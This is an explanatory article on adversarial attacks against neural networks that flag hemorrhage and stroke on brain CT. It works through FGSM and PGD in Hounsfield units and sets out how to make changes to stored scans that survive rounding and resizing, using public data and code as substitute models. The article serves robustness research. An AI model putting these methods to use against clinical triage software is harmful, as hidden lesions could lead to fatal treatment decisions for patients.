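# Adversarial perturbations of brain CT scans and the risk to automated lesion detection

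## How a brain CT scan becomes a lesion alert

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Hospitals usually take a head CT first when a patient has a suspected stroke or a serious head injury, because it is quick, widely available and good at showing bleeding. Doctors search the scan for lesions, areas of abnormal tissue that are mostly bleeding, stroke damage or tumours. Neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples, now do part of this search. They give each scan a score for the presence of a lesion, and a high enough score raises an alert.

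The network's input is a grid of numbers. A small change to those numbers, computed to reverse the network's answer, is called an adversarial perturbation. It can work even when it is too slight for a radiologist to see. How vulnerable a brain scan is to such a change depends on what the numbers measure and how they are processed between the scanner and the alert.

### The Hounsfield scale

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small volume of tissue weakens an X-ray beam. Physicists write this attenuation as μ. Software then converts μ to Hounsfield units (HU), a scale fixed by water and air. The University of Iowa's *Determination of Anatomic Density of Structures and Fatty Infiltration* gives the formula:

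HU = 1000 × (μ_tissue − μ_water) / μ_water

Water therefore has a value of 0. Air barely weakens the beam, so its value is −1000. One unit is a thousandth of water's attenuation.

Bhargava (2019), in *CT Imaging in Neurocritical Care*, puts bone at 700 to 3,000 HU. The values within the brain span a much narrower range, with white matter (the brain's wiring) at 20 to 30 HU, grey matter (where most of the cell bodies are) at 37 to 45 and hemorrhage at 45 to 65. The grey matter and hemorrhage ranges meet at 45. Other references differ by a few units for white and grey matter. Radiopaedia's *Hounsfield unit* lists 30 for white matter and 40 for grey, while StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, lists 25 and 40. StatPearls also puts blood at only 30 to 45, which is no brighter than grey matter. Clotting probably explains most of the difference between the two ranges for blood. According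 to Bhargava, blood grows denser on CT as it clots, stays bright for about a week and then fades.

Stroke damage from a blocked artery is harder to see than fresh blood. Tissue cut off from its blood supply takes up water, and its HU value falls, slowly at first. In *Feasibility and diagnostic accuracy of using brain attenuation changes on CT*, Mair, Alzahrani and colleagues (2020) measured this on 342 scans from 200 patients in a stroke trial, comparing each lesion with the mirror-image spot on the healthy side. Healthy tissue averaged 30.8 HU. Their fitted curve put the lesion at 86% of the healthy value three hours after onset, 82% at four and a half hours and 79% at six, or roughly 4.3, 5.5 and 6.5 HU lower. Four and a half hours is also the European licensing limit for the standard clot-dissolving drug, so doctors must decide whether to give it while the lesion is still this faint.

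Density alone does not show what a dark patch is, either. *Feasibility of CT attenuation values in distinguishing acute ischemic stroke* reports 18.9 HU for acute stroke lesions and 27.6 HU for healthy comparison tissue. Leukoaraiosis, a long-standing change in the white matter, measured 17.5 HU, which was not significantly different from the value for stroke lesions.

These differences have to stand out against noise, the random scatter of pixel values within tissue that ought to look uniform. Okimoto, Yasaka and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning reconstruction for improving the visualization of acute brain infarct*, measured it in the white matter of head scans with 4 mm slices. The standard deviation was 3.4 HU with a conventional method of reconstructing the image and 2.2 HU with a method that uses a neural network. In any one pixel, then, the noise is nearly as large as the whole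 signal of a three-hour stroke. The lesion is detectable only because it covers many pixels and the scatter averages out. If the noise in each pixel were independent, the mean of 100 pixels would wander by only 0.34 HU. (Noise in neighbouring CT pixels is correlated, so the real gain is smaller.)

In these measurements, white matter averaged 31.8 HU under conventional reconstruction and 37.2 HU under the neural method, from the same raw data. Changing the reconstruction software shifted the HU value of healthy tissue by more than a stroke does in three hours. X-ray voltage and scanner design also shift HU values, according to StatPearls. A network that must work on more than one scanner therefore has to rely on contrast, shape and position rather than a simple HU cut-off.

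Radiologists find early strokes difficult too. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked four readers to rate scans of 100 patients with suspected stroke, half of whom had one. The usual summary of such ratings is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1. The four readers scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on conventional images.

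### From the scanner's file to the network's input

*Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* (Burduja, Ionescu and Verga, 2020) describes a hemorrhage detection network in enough detail to trace a scan through it. Each scan is a set of files in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and has about 35 slices. Each slice has 512 × 512 pixels at 16 bits per pixel, which allows 65,536 intensity levels.

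Most monitors show only 256 levels of grey. Radiologists therefore pick a window, a range of HU that the software stretches to fill the grey scale. A window has a centre C and a width W, and the scaled value of a pixel is

v = (HU − (C − W/2)) / W

with everything below 0 set to 0 and everything above 1 set to 1. Burduja and colleagues use three windows that radiologists recommend for finding bleeding, and stack the results like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. The formula gives these values for typical tissues:

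| Tissue | Brain window (centre 40, width 80) | Subdural window (centre 80, width 200) | Soft tissue window (centre 40, width 380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, −1000 HU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water, 0 HU | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| White matter, 25 HU | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Grey matter, 40 HU | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Clotted blood, 55 HU | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Bone, 1,000 HU | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The brain window maps grey matter to 0.50 and blood to 0.69, a difference of 0.19. In the soft tissue window, the same 15 HU difference is only 0.04. The 4.3 HU deficit of a three-hour stroke spans about 14 of the 256 grey levels in the brain window and about three in the soft tissue window. Clipping also removes some differences entirely, so a change of 50 HU inside dense bone does not appear in any of the three channels.

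Next the program shrinks each slice from 512 to 256 pixels a side by linear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. This cut the time per slice from 128 milliseconds to 36, which mattered because the team was training on a free service that stopped every run after nine hours. Shrinking the slices also loses detail. Kuo, Häne and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography*, point out that a hemorrhage may cover only about 100 pixels in a scan of more than a million, and the reduction would leave about 25 of those.

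Other teams give their networks different inputs. Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Examination-Level Supervision for Deep Learning–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Head CT Scans*, give their network only the brain window. So the same change to the original file can reach two hemorrhage networks in quite different forms.

### From scores to an alert

The main part of the Burduja system is an image network with about 88 million parameters, which was trained on 940 million ordinary pictures before any CT scans. For each slice, it produces six scores between 0 and 1. Five are for types of hemorrhage, classified by where in or around the brain the blood lies, and the sixth is for any hemorrhage. It also produces 2,048 numerical features, which the system condenses to 120. A second network, designed for sequences, then processes the features of all slices in order and revises the scores,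 so a suspicious spot on one slice counts for less if the slices above and below are clean.

The scores can depend on parts of the scan outside the lesion. Burduja and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the first network's output, and asked doctors to judge 414 of them, all from difficult or disputed scans. The doctors rated 54% as correct, 19% as partly correct and 27% as incorrect. For bleeding into the space around the brain, the maps tended to highlight the eye sockets, sinuses and nasal cavities. Heat maps of this sort are coarse, and these were hard cases, but they suggest that pixels well away from a hemorrhage can change its score.

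The last step is a threshold. Above it the software reports a lesion, below it none. In a hospital the result may go to a triage tool, software that moves suspected urgent scans up the radiologist's reading list. Wherever the threshold lies, the software will make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a scan with a lesion that the software passes as clear. A false positive is an alert on a scan without one. Two rates describe the balance:

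- Sensitivity is the share of scans with a lesion that the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of scans without a lesion that it leaves alone.

Kuo and colleagues show how much the threshold matters. On 200 test scans, their network achieved 100% sensitivity and 87% specificity at one threshold, and 96% sensitivity and 98% specificity at a stricter one. The stricter threshold missed one hemorrhage and raised four false alarms. Those figures imply that about 25 scans had bleeding and 175 did not, so catching the last hemorrhage meant nearly 20 more false alarms. That can be worthwhile, because doctors may give clot-dissolving drugs to a stroke patient whose scan shows no bleeding, and the drugs could kill a patient with an overlooked hemorrhage.

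Research papers often don't specify the threshold. Burduja and colleagues give none, and the published model card for the network of Teneggi and colleagues lists it as "not explicitly specified". This gap matters for studying attacks, because an attack only has to move the score across the threshold. A scan whose score is close to the threshold needs a much smaller change than one with a score near 0 or 1.

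### Training data and accuracy

Both of those networks learned from one public collection, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) assembled in 2019 for a competition. It holds 874,035 images from over 25,000 brain scans, with labels from more than 60 volunteer radiologists (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025, *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset*). It is the largest public collection of its kind.

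The training dataset's mix of patients differs from an emergency department's. A university in São Paulo supplied every brain CT it had performed in a year, but Stanford selected half normal and half abnormal scans, and Thomas Jefferson University Hospital searched its reports for particular types of hemorrhage. As a result, about 41% of the training scans show bleeding. Some labels are also wrong, most commonly because only one image was marked when the finding ran through the whole scan. Burduja and colleagues had doctors recheck 100 scans with 600 labels in total, and the doctors judged at least 25 of the labels wrong.

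On 744 scans held back from training, the Burduja system reached a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 95.8% for hemorrhage of any type. It missed 18 of 319 scans with bleeding and raised a false alarm on 18 of 425 without. Its sensitivity on individual slices was lower, at 86.1%. It did worst on the rarest type, bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, which it detected in four out of ten scans that had it. A year earlier, Kuo and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.991 for their system on their 200 scans, and it did better than two of the four radiologists they compared it with.

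Those results are now six and seven years old. In *An Explainable Multi-Model Ensemble for Brain Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*, Mousavi, Samzadeh Kermani and colleagues (October 2026) reported correctly classifying 95.35% of single slices as normal or as one of five types of hemorrhage. Their images carried no patient identifiers, so the team had to divide them into training and test sets image by image rather than by patient. Two nearly identical neighbouring slices from one patient can therefore end up in different sets, which inflates the measured accuracy. The team also did not test on scans from another source.

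For stroke, *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT* (Xu, Yao and Qian, 2026) reported accuracies of 98.2% and 96.5% on two sets of single slices. For the first set, it also reported a precision (the share of alerts that are right) of 0.9766, a recall (another word for sensitivity) of 0.9740, and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.9805. These three figures are inconsistent if they use the same averaging over classes, because an F1 score cannot then exceed the average of precision and recall. Although the newest accuracies are high, the older studies remain a more reliable guide for whole scans.

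### What makes a perturbation adversarial

All these accuracies are for scans that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the network's input image x, computed so that the network gives a wrong output for x + δ. The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If pixel values are scaled so that the window runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of 0.8 HU per pixel in the brain window and 3.8 HU in the soft tissue window, so a value of ε means little for CT unless the window is also given.

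In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate its gradient, a list of how much the score would rise or fall with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both use this gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model, but can submit scans and observe the outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer, since a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. Hospital software will usually be a black box to an outsider, but a substitute is not hard to obtain because the RSNA scans are open to researchers and the code of Burduja and colleagues is free to download.

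The gradient also distinguishes an adversarial perturbation from random noise. For small changes, the score shifts by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times change. Random noise pushes the score up at some pixels and down at others, so most of its effect cancels. An attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that they all push the score in the same direction. If all pixels mattered equally, this would move the score √n times as far as a typical random change of the same size, where n is the number of pixels, or 256 times as far for a 256 × 256 slice. Pixels do not matter equally and real networks are not linear, so the true advantage will differ. But this effect explains how a network can cope with 3 HU of scanner noise on every scan and still fail on a computed change of less than 1 HU. It also means that robustness to noise is weak evidence of robustness to attack.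 Xu and colleagues train their classifier to give steady answers when noise or window settings vary, which is useful in a hospital but a much easier test than a change designed to fool the classifier.

Forgery adds a hemorrhage to the scan image or erases one, which misleads the radiologist as well as the software. To fake a hemorrhage, an attacker must raise a whole patch of grey matter from 40 HU to the 55 or 60 HU of blood. An adversarial perturbation changes the software's output but leaves the scan looking the same to a radiologist. The two are easy to distinguish for hemorrhage, since a change of 1 HU cannot hide a contrast of 15 HU. They are harder to distinguish for early stroke, because a three-hour stroke differs from healthy brain by only 4.3 HU. An ε of 0.05 in the brain window allows a change of 4 HU, and an even shift of that size across the damaged area would remove nearly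 all of the difference, hiding the lesion from the radiologist too.

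## A hemorrhage classifier under attack, worked in Hounsfield units

FGSM and PGD are the two standard ways to compute an adversarial perturbation. FGSM dates from 2014 and PGD became established in 2017, but researchers still test medical networks with both. For example, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) used them on classifiers of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain tumour MRI in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. Neither method is specific to CT. How much they could affect a hemorrhage classifier depends on how the network combines its inputs and how preprocessing alters a small change in HU before it reaches the network.

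### The formulas

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM, which takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

- x is the image, here one slice as a grid of numbers from 0 to 1.
- y is the correct label, for instance 1 for a slice with a hemorrhage and 0 for one without.
- θ stands for the network's parameters, which stay fixed during the attack.
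- J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer for x gets further from y.
- ∇ₓJ is the gradient, here of the loss with respect to each pixel.
- sign turns each of those numbers into +1, −1 or 0.
- ε is the perturbation bound.

Training adjusts θ over many images to lower J, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise J. Both need the same kind of gradient calculation, so an FGSM attack on one slice takes little more computing than a single training step.

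The sign function discards the size of the gradient. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the bound applies to each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing any pixel less than it allows. If the limit were on the overall change instead (say, the square root of the summed squares), the attack would follow the gradient itself and change influential pixels more. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) uses a limit of that kind, because what a person notices depends on both how many pixels change and how much each one changes.

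PGD repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In the same symbols:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x(t), y))]

Here t counts the steps and α is the size of each one. Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. The attacker computes a new gradient from the current image at every step. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) has typical settings of ε = 0.03, α = 0.0015 and 20 steps. Twenty steps of 0.0015 add up to 0.03, so a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit on the last step.

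PGD often starts from a random point within the allowed range instead of the original image. To check whether the method was missing better attacks, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended in different places, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD, which is why a network's accuracy under PGD became the usual measure of its robustness.

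### A linear example

The numbers here are an illustration. The weights are invented, and no real hemorrhage network is this simple.

The classifier in this example is a logistic regression. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its input is one 256 × 256 slice in the brain window, or 65,536 numbers. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. The slice contains a hemorrhage, and the classifier gives a hemorrhage probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a score of 2.20.

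FGSM lowers each pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises each pixel with a negative weight by ε. For logistic regression this is exactly the most damaging change within the bound, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Let ε be 0.004, a value that *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* uses for PGD attacks on cancer images. It is about one grey level out of 256. Each pixel then lowers the score by only 0.00004, but there are 65,536 of them:

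0.004 × 65,536 × 0.01 = 2.62

The score falls from 2.20 to −0.42 and the probability from 0.90 to about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the alert disappears. The same attack with its signs reversed would raise a clean slice's probability from 0.10 to 0.60.

If the average pixel value is 0.3 and no constant is added, the positive terms in the sum come to about 98.3 and the negative terms to about −96.1. The score of 2.2 is the small difference between them. The attack lowers each total by 1.3, a change of little more than 1%, which makes the score negative.

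Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.004 at random, the typical shift in the score is 0.004 × 0.01 × √65,536, or about 0.01, and the probability stays within about 0.001 of 0.90. Experiments on real networks show the same contrast. In the brain MRI study *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, random noise as large as the FGSM perturbations changed none of the model's classifications.

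Ordinary scanner noise changes pixels much more than the attack does but affects the score much less. With conventional reconstruction, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.4 HU, or 0.0425 in the brain window. If the noise were independent from pixel to pixel, it would typically shift the score by 0.11 and leave the probability between 0.89 and 0.91. The attack shifts the score 24 times as far while changing each pixel by less than a tenth of that standard deviation.

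The attack can change the score more than the hemorrhage does. Suppose the hemorrhage covers 1,000 pixels and is 15 HU brighter than grey matter, or 0.19 in the brain window. If every weight on those pixels were positive, the hemorrhage would add 1.9 to the score. The attack subtracts 2.62 because its changes, though tiny, cover 65 times the area.

The attacker needs an ε of 0.0034 to lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.5, 0.0070 to lower it from 0.99, and 0.0006 to lower it from 0.60. In the brain window, these are 0.27, 0.56 and 0.05 HU. The weights matter as much as the starting probability. If they were half as large, the original attack would lower the probability from 0.90 to only 0.71.

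PGD has no advantage over FGSM here because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. With steps of 0.001, PGD reaches the bound after four steps, at the same point as FGSM, and the projection cancels every later step. Any advantage PGD has on real networks comes from their curvature.

### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that real networks are vulnerable for essentially the same reason as the classifier in this example. Networks use components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, and with many inputs, that is enough for small changes to add up. Their main evidence was the success of an attack derived from a linear approximation. It gave one deep network an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, and another network an error rate of 87.15% on small colour photographs at ε = 0.1.

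Those perturbations are large for CT. An ε of 0.25 in the brain window is 20 HU, more than the contrast between grey matter and blood. Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled GoogLeNet, a deep network for everyday photographs, with a change of one grey level, which would be 0.31 HU in the brain window. They demonstrated this on a single picture, but it is much closer to the attacks that matter here.

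Tanay and Griffin object that the number of inputs explains less than it seems to. If a linear classifier gets more pixels with similar weights and values, the attack's effect and the unaltered image's score grow in proportion. They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over 50 times as many inputs. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the images took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size. They also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise and the right half is either black or white. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning that half grey, which is easy to see.

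The objection applies to the hemorrhage example too. To get a score of 2.2 from totals of nearly 100, the positive and negative terms must almost cancel, and the illustration assumes that they do. A classifier that gave weight only to pixels containing blood would be far harder to fool. If only 1,000 pixels counted, the attack would shift the score by 0.04. But a hemorrhage can be almost anywhere in the head, so a linear classifier can't do this. A deep network can in principle, but experiments are needed to show whether trained ones do. The heat maps of Burduja and colleagues often highlighted regions away from the bleeding, which is not an encouraging sign.

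Tanay and Griffin suggest a different cause. Real images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel grids. A network's boundary between two classes can separate these images correctly and still lie very close to the sheet, because the training data don't constrain the boundary's tilt in directions in which real images hardly vary. A small change to an image can then move it off the sheet and across the boundary.

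Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear: they follow one linear formula within each small region of the input space and switch to another at its edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to locate every switch along a straight line between two images. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas the linear explanation, if exact, would place both images in the same region. The formulas also differed enough between regions that the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer switches, so they were more linear in this respect.

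That is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least for the small images they tested. FGSM still works, because the gradient only has to point roughly the right way for enough pixels, but it means that nobody can calculate a real network's weak point from its gradient alone. PGD partly makes up for this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes PGD as making a new linear approximation of the loss around the current image at each step.

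The size of the perturbation also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations aligned less with the initial gradient as the allowed change grew, and a few pointed against it. A linear approximation should therefore be more accurate at 0.004 than at the 0.1 or 0.25 used in the early experiments, though how much more accurate for a CT network is unknown.

The results of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska contain another sign of curvature. When they added random noise to an attacked image, the classifier usually returned to its original answer. This could not happen in the linear example, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would typically move the score by 0.08, leaving nearly all of the attack's 2.62 in place. The attacked images must often have been in small or narrow regions of error, which random noise was likely to move them out of.

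Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, summarise another explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, that training images contain faint patterns which do help to predict the label. A network learns to use these patterns although a person would not, and an attack alters them. The RSNA brain scans could plausibly contain such patterns. The contributing hospitals selected their scans in different ways, so a faint trace of the scanner or the reconstruction software would help to predict which scans show bleeding. This is speculation, but training a network to identify the hospital from the scan could test it.

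### What ε means in HU

To convert ε to HU, multiply it by the width of the window.

| ε | Brain window (80 HU wide) | Subdural window (200 HU wide) | Soft tissue window (380 HU wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 HU | 0.2 HU | 0.38 HU |
| 0.004 | 0.32 HU | 0.8 HU | 1.5 HU |
| 0.01 | 0.8 HU | 2 HU | 3.8 HU |
| 0.03 | 2.4 HU | 6 HU | 11.4 HU |
| 0.25 | 20 HU | 50 HU | 95 HU |

An ε of 0.004 allows changes well below scanner noise in all three windows. At 0.03, the allowed change in the brain window is still less than the 4.3 HU contrast of a three-hour stroke, but in the soft tissue window it is more than twice that contrast and close to the difference between grey matter and blood.

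The conversion works only if ε refers to the window scaled from 0 to 1, but many programs rescale the image again. Burduja and colleagues subtract the average of each channel and divide by its standard deviation, which is 0.3161 for the brain window. An ε of 0.01 on that final scale is 0.0032 of the window, or 0.25 HU instead of 0.8.

Other programs don't use a window at all. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) studied networks that look for stroke damage on brain CT scans whose values below 0 HU are set to zero and whose slices are each divided by their brightest value. If that value is bone at 2,000 HU, an ε of 0.004 allows a change of 8 HU, which is 25 times as much as in the brain window and enough to hide an early stroke completely. The allowed change also varies from slice to slice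 with the densest bone.

### What CT processing does to the attack

So far the attacker has changed the network's input directly. An attacker who can alter only the stored scan needs changes that remain after the scan is processed into that input. The results below are calculations for a Burduja-style pipeline, using the linear example, and nobody has measured them on a real system.

CT files usually store whole HU. An attack with ε = 0.004, computed for the brain window, might change a pixel from 37 to 37.32 HU, which ordinary rounding returns to 37 when the file is saved. The same happens at every other pixel, because they all start at whole numbers and none changes by as much as half a unit, so the saved file contains no trace of the attack. To survive rounding, the attack would need an ε above 0.00625.

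*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes how attacks computed with real numbers can fail when converted to the whole numbers stored in an image file. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats this problem as minor, reporting that rounding to 256 grey levels rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1. But that attack moves each pixel by about 25 grey levels, so a rounding error of half a level hardly matters. An attack of 0.32 HU is smaller than one storage step in a file of whole HU, so rounding can erase it.

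Attackers can also take rounding into account. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* includes a repair that changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, and it never failed in those experiments. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether each pixel should round up or down. On a CT scan, this means changing some pixels by 1 HU, or 0.0125 in the brain window. That exceeds a bound of 0.004, but the bound only approximates what people can see, and 1 HU is well below scanner noise.

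Resizing gives the attacker finer control because whole-number changes in the file become fractional changes at the network's input. When the software shrinks a slice from 512 to 256 pixels a side, each new pixel is roughly the average of four stored pixels, with exact proportions that depend on how the program aligns the two grids. Raising one of the four by 1 HU raises the average by 0.25 HU, and raising two raises it by 0.5 HU. In the linear example, altering one stored pixel in every block of four shifts the score by 2.05 and brings the probability to 0.54. Altering two brings it to 0.13.

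Burduja and colleagues also convert each window to an 8-bit image with 256 grey levels, which rounds the values again. In the brain window, a change of 1 HU is about three grey levels, so rounding does not remove it. In the soft tissue window, it is only two-thirds of a level and changes the grey level of about two pixels in three. Rounding still preserves the average effect, because pixel values lie at varying distances from the next rounding point and a small change moves some of them past it. Saving in whole HU is more destructive only because every pixel starts exactly on a whole number.

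Resizing weakens attacks that were not designed for it. *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness* describes FGSM perturbations as looking to a person like fine-grained, low-intensity noise, which averaging suppresses. If an attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute network that takes full 512 × 512 slices, and its signs vary independently between neighbouring pixels, averaging each block of four pixels halves its typical amplitude. An attacker who includes the resizing step in the gradient calculation avoids this loss, because all four pixels in a block then get the same sign.

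Clipping hides any change to air, fat or dense bone from the brain channel. If 40% of the slice lies within the window, the attacker can use only those pixels, and the original shift of 2.62 shrinks to 1.05, which leaves the probability at 0.76. To compensate, the attacker has to change those pixels by more.

| Change to the slice (linear example) | Change at the network's input | Shift in score | Hemorrhage probability |
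|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.32 HU everywhere, written straight to the input | 0.004 | 2.62 | 0.40 |
| 0.32 HU everywhere, saved in whole HU | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 HU on one stored pixel in four | 0.0031 | 2.05 | 0.54 |
| 1 HU on two stored pixels in four | 0.0063 | 4.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 HU on two in four, 40% of the slice in the window | 0.0063 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 HU on all four, 40% of the slice in the window | 0.0125 | 3.28 | 0.25 |

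Rounding and clipping together increase the change the attack needs from about a third of a Hounsfield unit (HU) to 1 HU. This would not protect a real network that was as sensitive as the linear example, because a 1 HU change is also invisible.

The three windows constrain the attack because the network's three input channels all come from the same stored pixels. A change of 0.32 HU moves the brain channel by 0.004, the subdural channel by 0.0016 and the soft tissue channel by 0.0008, always in the same direction. No scan file could make a pixel brighter in one window and darker in another. An experimenter who overlooked this and perturbed each channel separately, with weights of 0.01 in every channel and ε = 0.004, would shift the score by 7.9. With the channels linked, the shift would be 4.2 if the three weights for each pixel agreed in sign. If their signs were unrelated, it would average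 2.6, because the two wider windows would add to the shift at some pixels and reduce it at others. Perturbing the channels separately would therefore overstate the attack by a factor of two or three.

The second network in the Burduja system reads the whole scan, so it might offset a change to a single slice. The change could still affect the result, because the first network's scores also feed directly into the final layer. Hiding a hemorrhage that spans five slices would probably require altering all five, which mainly takes more computation for an attacker with access to the whole scan. The attacker can calculate the gradient through both networks at once, and 35 slices provide about 2.3 million pixels per window to alter, instead of 65,536.

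### The nearest tests on brain CT

No published study appears to have computed an adversarial perturbation against a network that detects hemorrhage or stroke on brain CT. This is less certain for brain tumours, but the tumour attacks mentioned above were all on MRI. The closest attack on CT is probably *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which used scans of a test object.

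This gap is not evidence that the networks are robust. Researchers could run a convincing test with the public RSNA scans and the Burduja code. They would change the stored HU values by whole numbers, run the complete scan through the software and count how many true hemorrhages scored below a threshold fixed in advance.

The existing tests on head CT use random noise. Ghosal and colleagues added it to brain CT slices from patients with stroke and tested whether networks could still identify the slices with visible damage. Their test set had 809 slices from 10 patients, and 242 of the slices had a lesion. They measured average precision, which is 1 when every slice with a lesion ranks above every slice without one, and would be about 0.30 here for random ranking. An existing network scored between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the noise level. Its ranking was usable, but at a fixed cut-off of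 0.5 it caught at most 12.8% of the slices with lesions. Removing the noise first with another network reduced this sensitivity to zero. The history of the existing network is lost, so it isn't clear what it was originally trained to find. Ghosal and colleagues also trained new networks on noisy slices, starting from one pretrained on everyday photographs, and these scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on average.

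Even at the mildest setting in this experiment, if the brightest bone were 2,000 HU, brain tissue at 30 HU would have a noise level of about 39 HU, over 100 times the 0.32 HU of the linear example. Individual pixels would jump between 0, 50 and 100 HU. A network can evidently learn to find strokes through very heavy random noise, although the position of the slice in the head may have helped, since some levels of the brain contain lesions more often than others.

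Training a network to handle random noise doesn't protect it against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with random noise as large as their FGSM perturbations. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% without noise training. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Random noise can also be harmful. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, trained a network to recognise which part of the body a CT slice shows, an easier task than finding a lesion. They then scanned a life-size model of a human body 150 times at each of four places, using the scanner's lowest dose setting. Noise alone changed the network's classification on 18% of the brain and neck scans and 57.3% of the chest scans, but on none of the abdomen scans. Real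 scanner noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so it cancels less completely than in the linear example, and some slices may have been close to a decision boundary.

Peng and colleagues also trained 100 networks with the same data and settings, so the networks differed only because of chance in training. Fourteen had problems with low-dose noise. If the effects of attacks vary in the same way, testing one hemorrhage network would not show whether another trained the same way is vulnerable.

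## Attacks on cancer classifiers for CT, mammography and brain MRI

Joel, Umrao and colleagues trained three cancer classifiers at Yale and attacked them with adversarial perturbations in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021, published in a journal in 2022). One network classified spots on chest CT, another lesions on mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and the third lesions on brain MRI. None of the CT images showed a brain, and the MRI pixel values are not in HU because MRI records radio signals from tissue instead of X-ray attenuation. But the results are easy to compare across the three kinds of image because the team used the same type of network and the same attacks on all of them.

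### The Yale study

The network classified each lesion as cancer or not cancer. The CT set held 2,600 lung nodules, small round spots that radiologists had found in a public collection of 1,018 chest scans. Radiologists labeled nodules without a pathology report by consensus, so some labels may be wrong. The mammography set held 1,696 lesions. The MRI set held 4,000 lesions from 831 patients on a hospital's register of brain metastases, which are cancers that have spread to the brain.

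Joel and colleagues used two-thirds of each dataset to fine-tune VGG16, an older image network pretrained on other images. Their version has about 122 million parameters, and for CT it was trained on only about 1,700 nodules. They attacked the images in the remaining third with full access to the model. PGD took ten steps of ε/4 each.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy, lung CT | Accuracy, mammography | Accuracy, brain MRI |
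|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 52.0% | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| FGSM | 0.004 | 31.1% | 24.5% | 43.0% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| PGD | 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |

The two classes were equally common, so guessing would give 50%. At ε = 0.004, all three networks did much worse than that.

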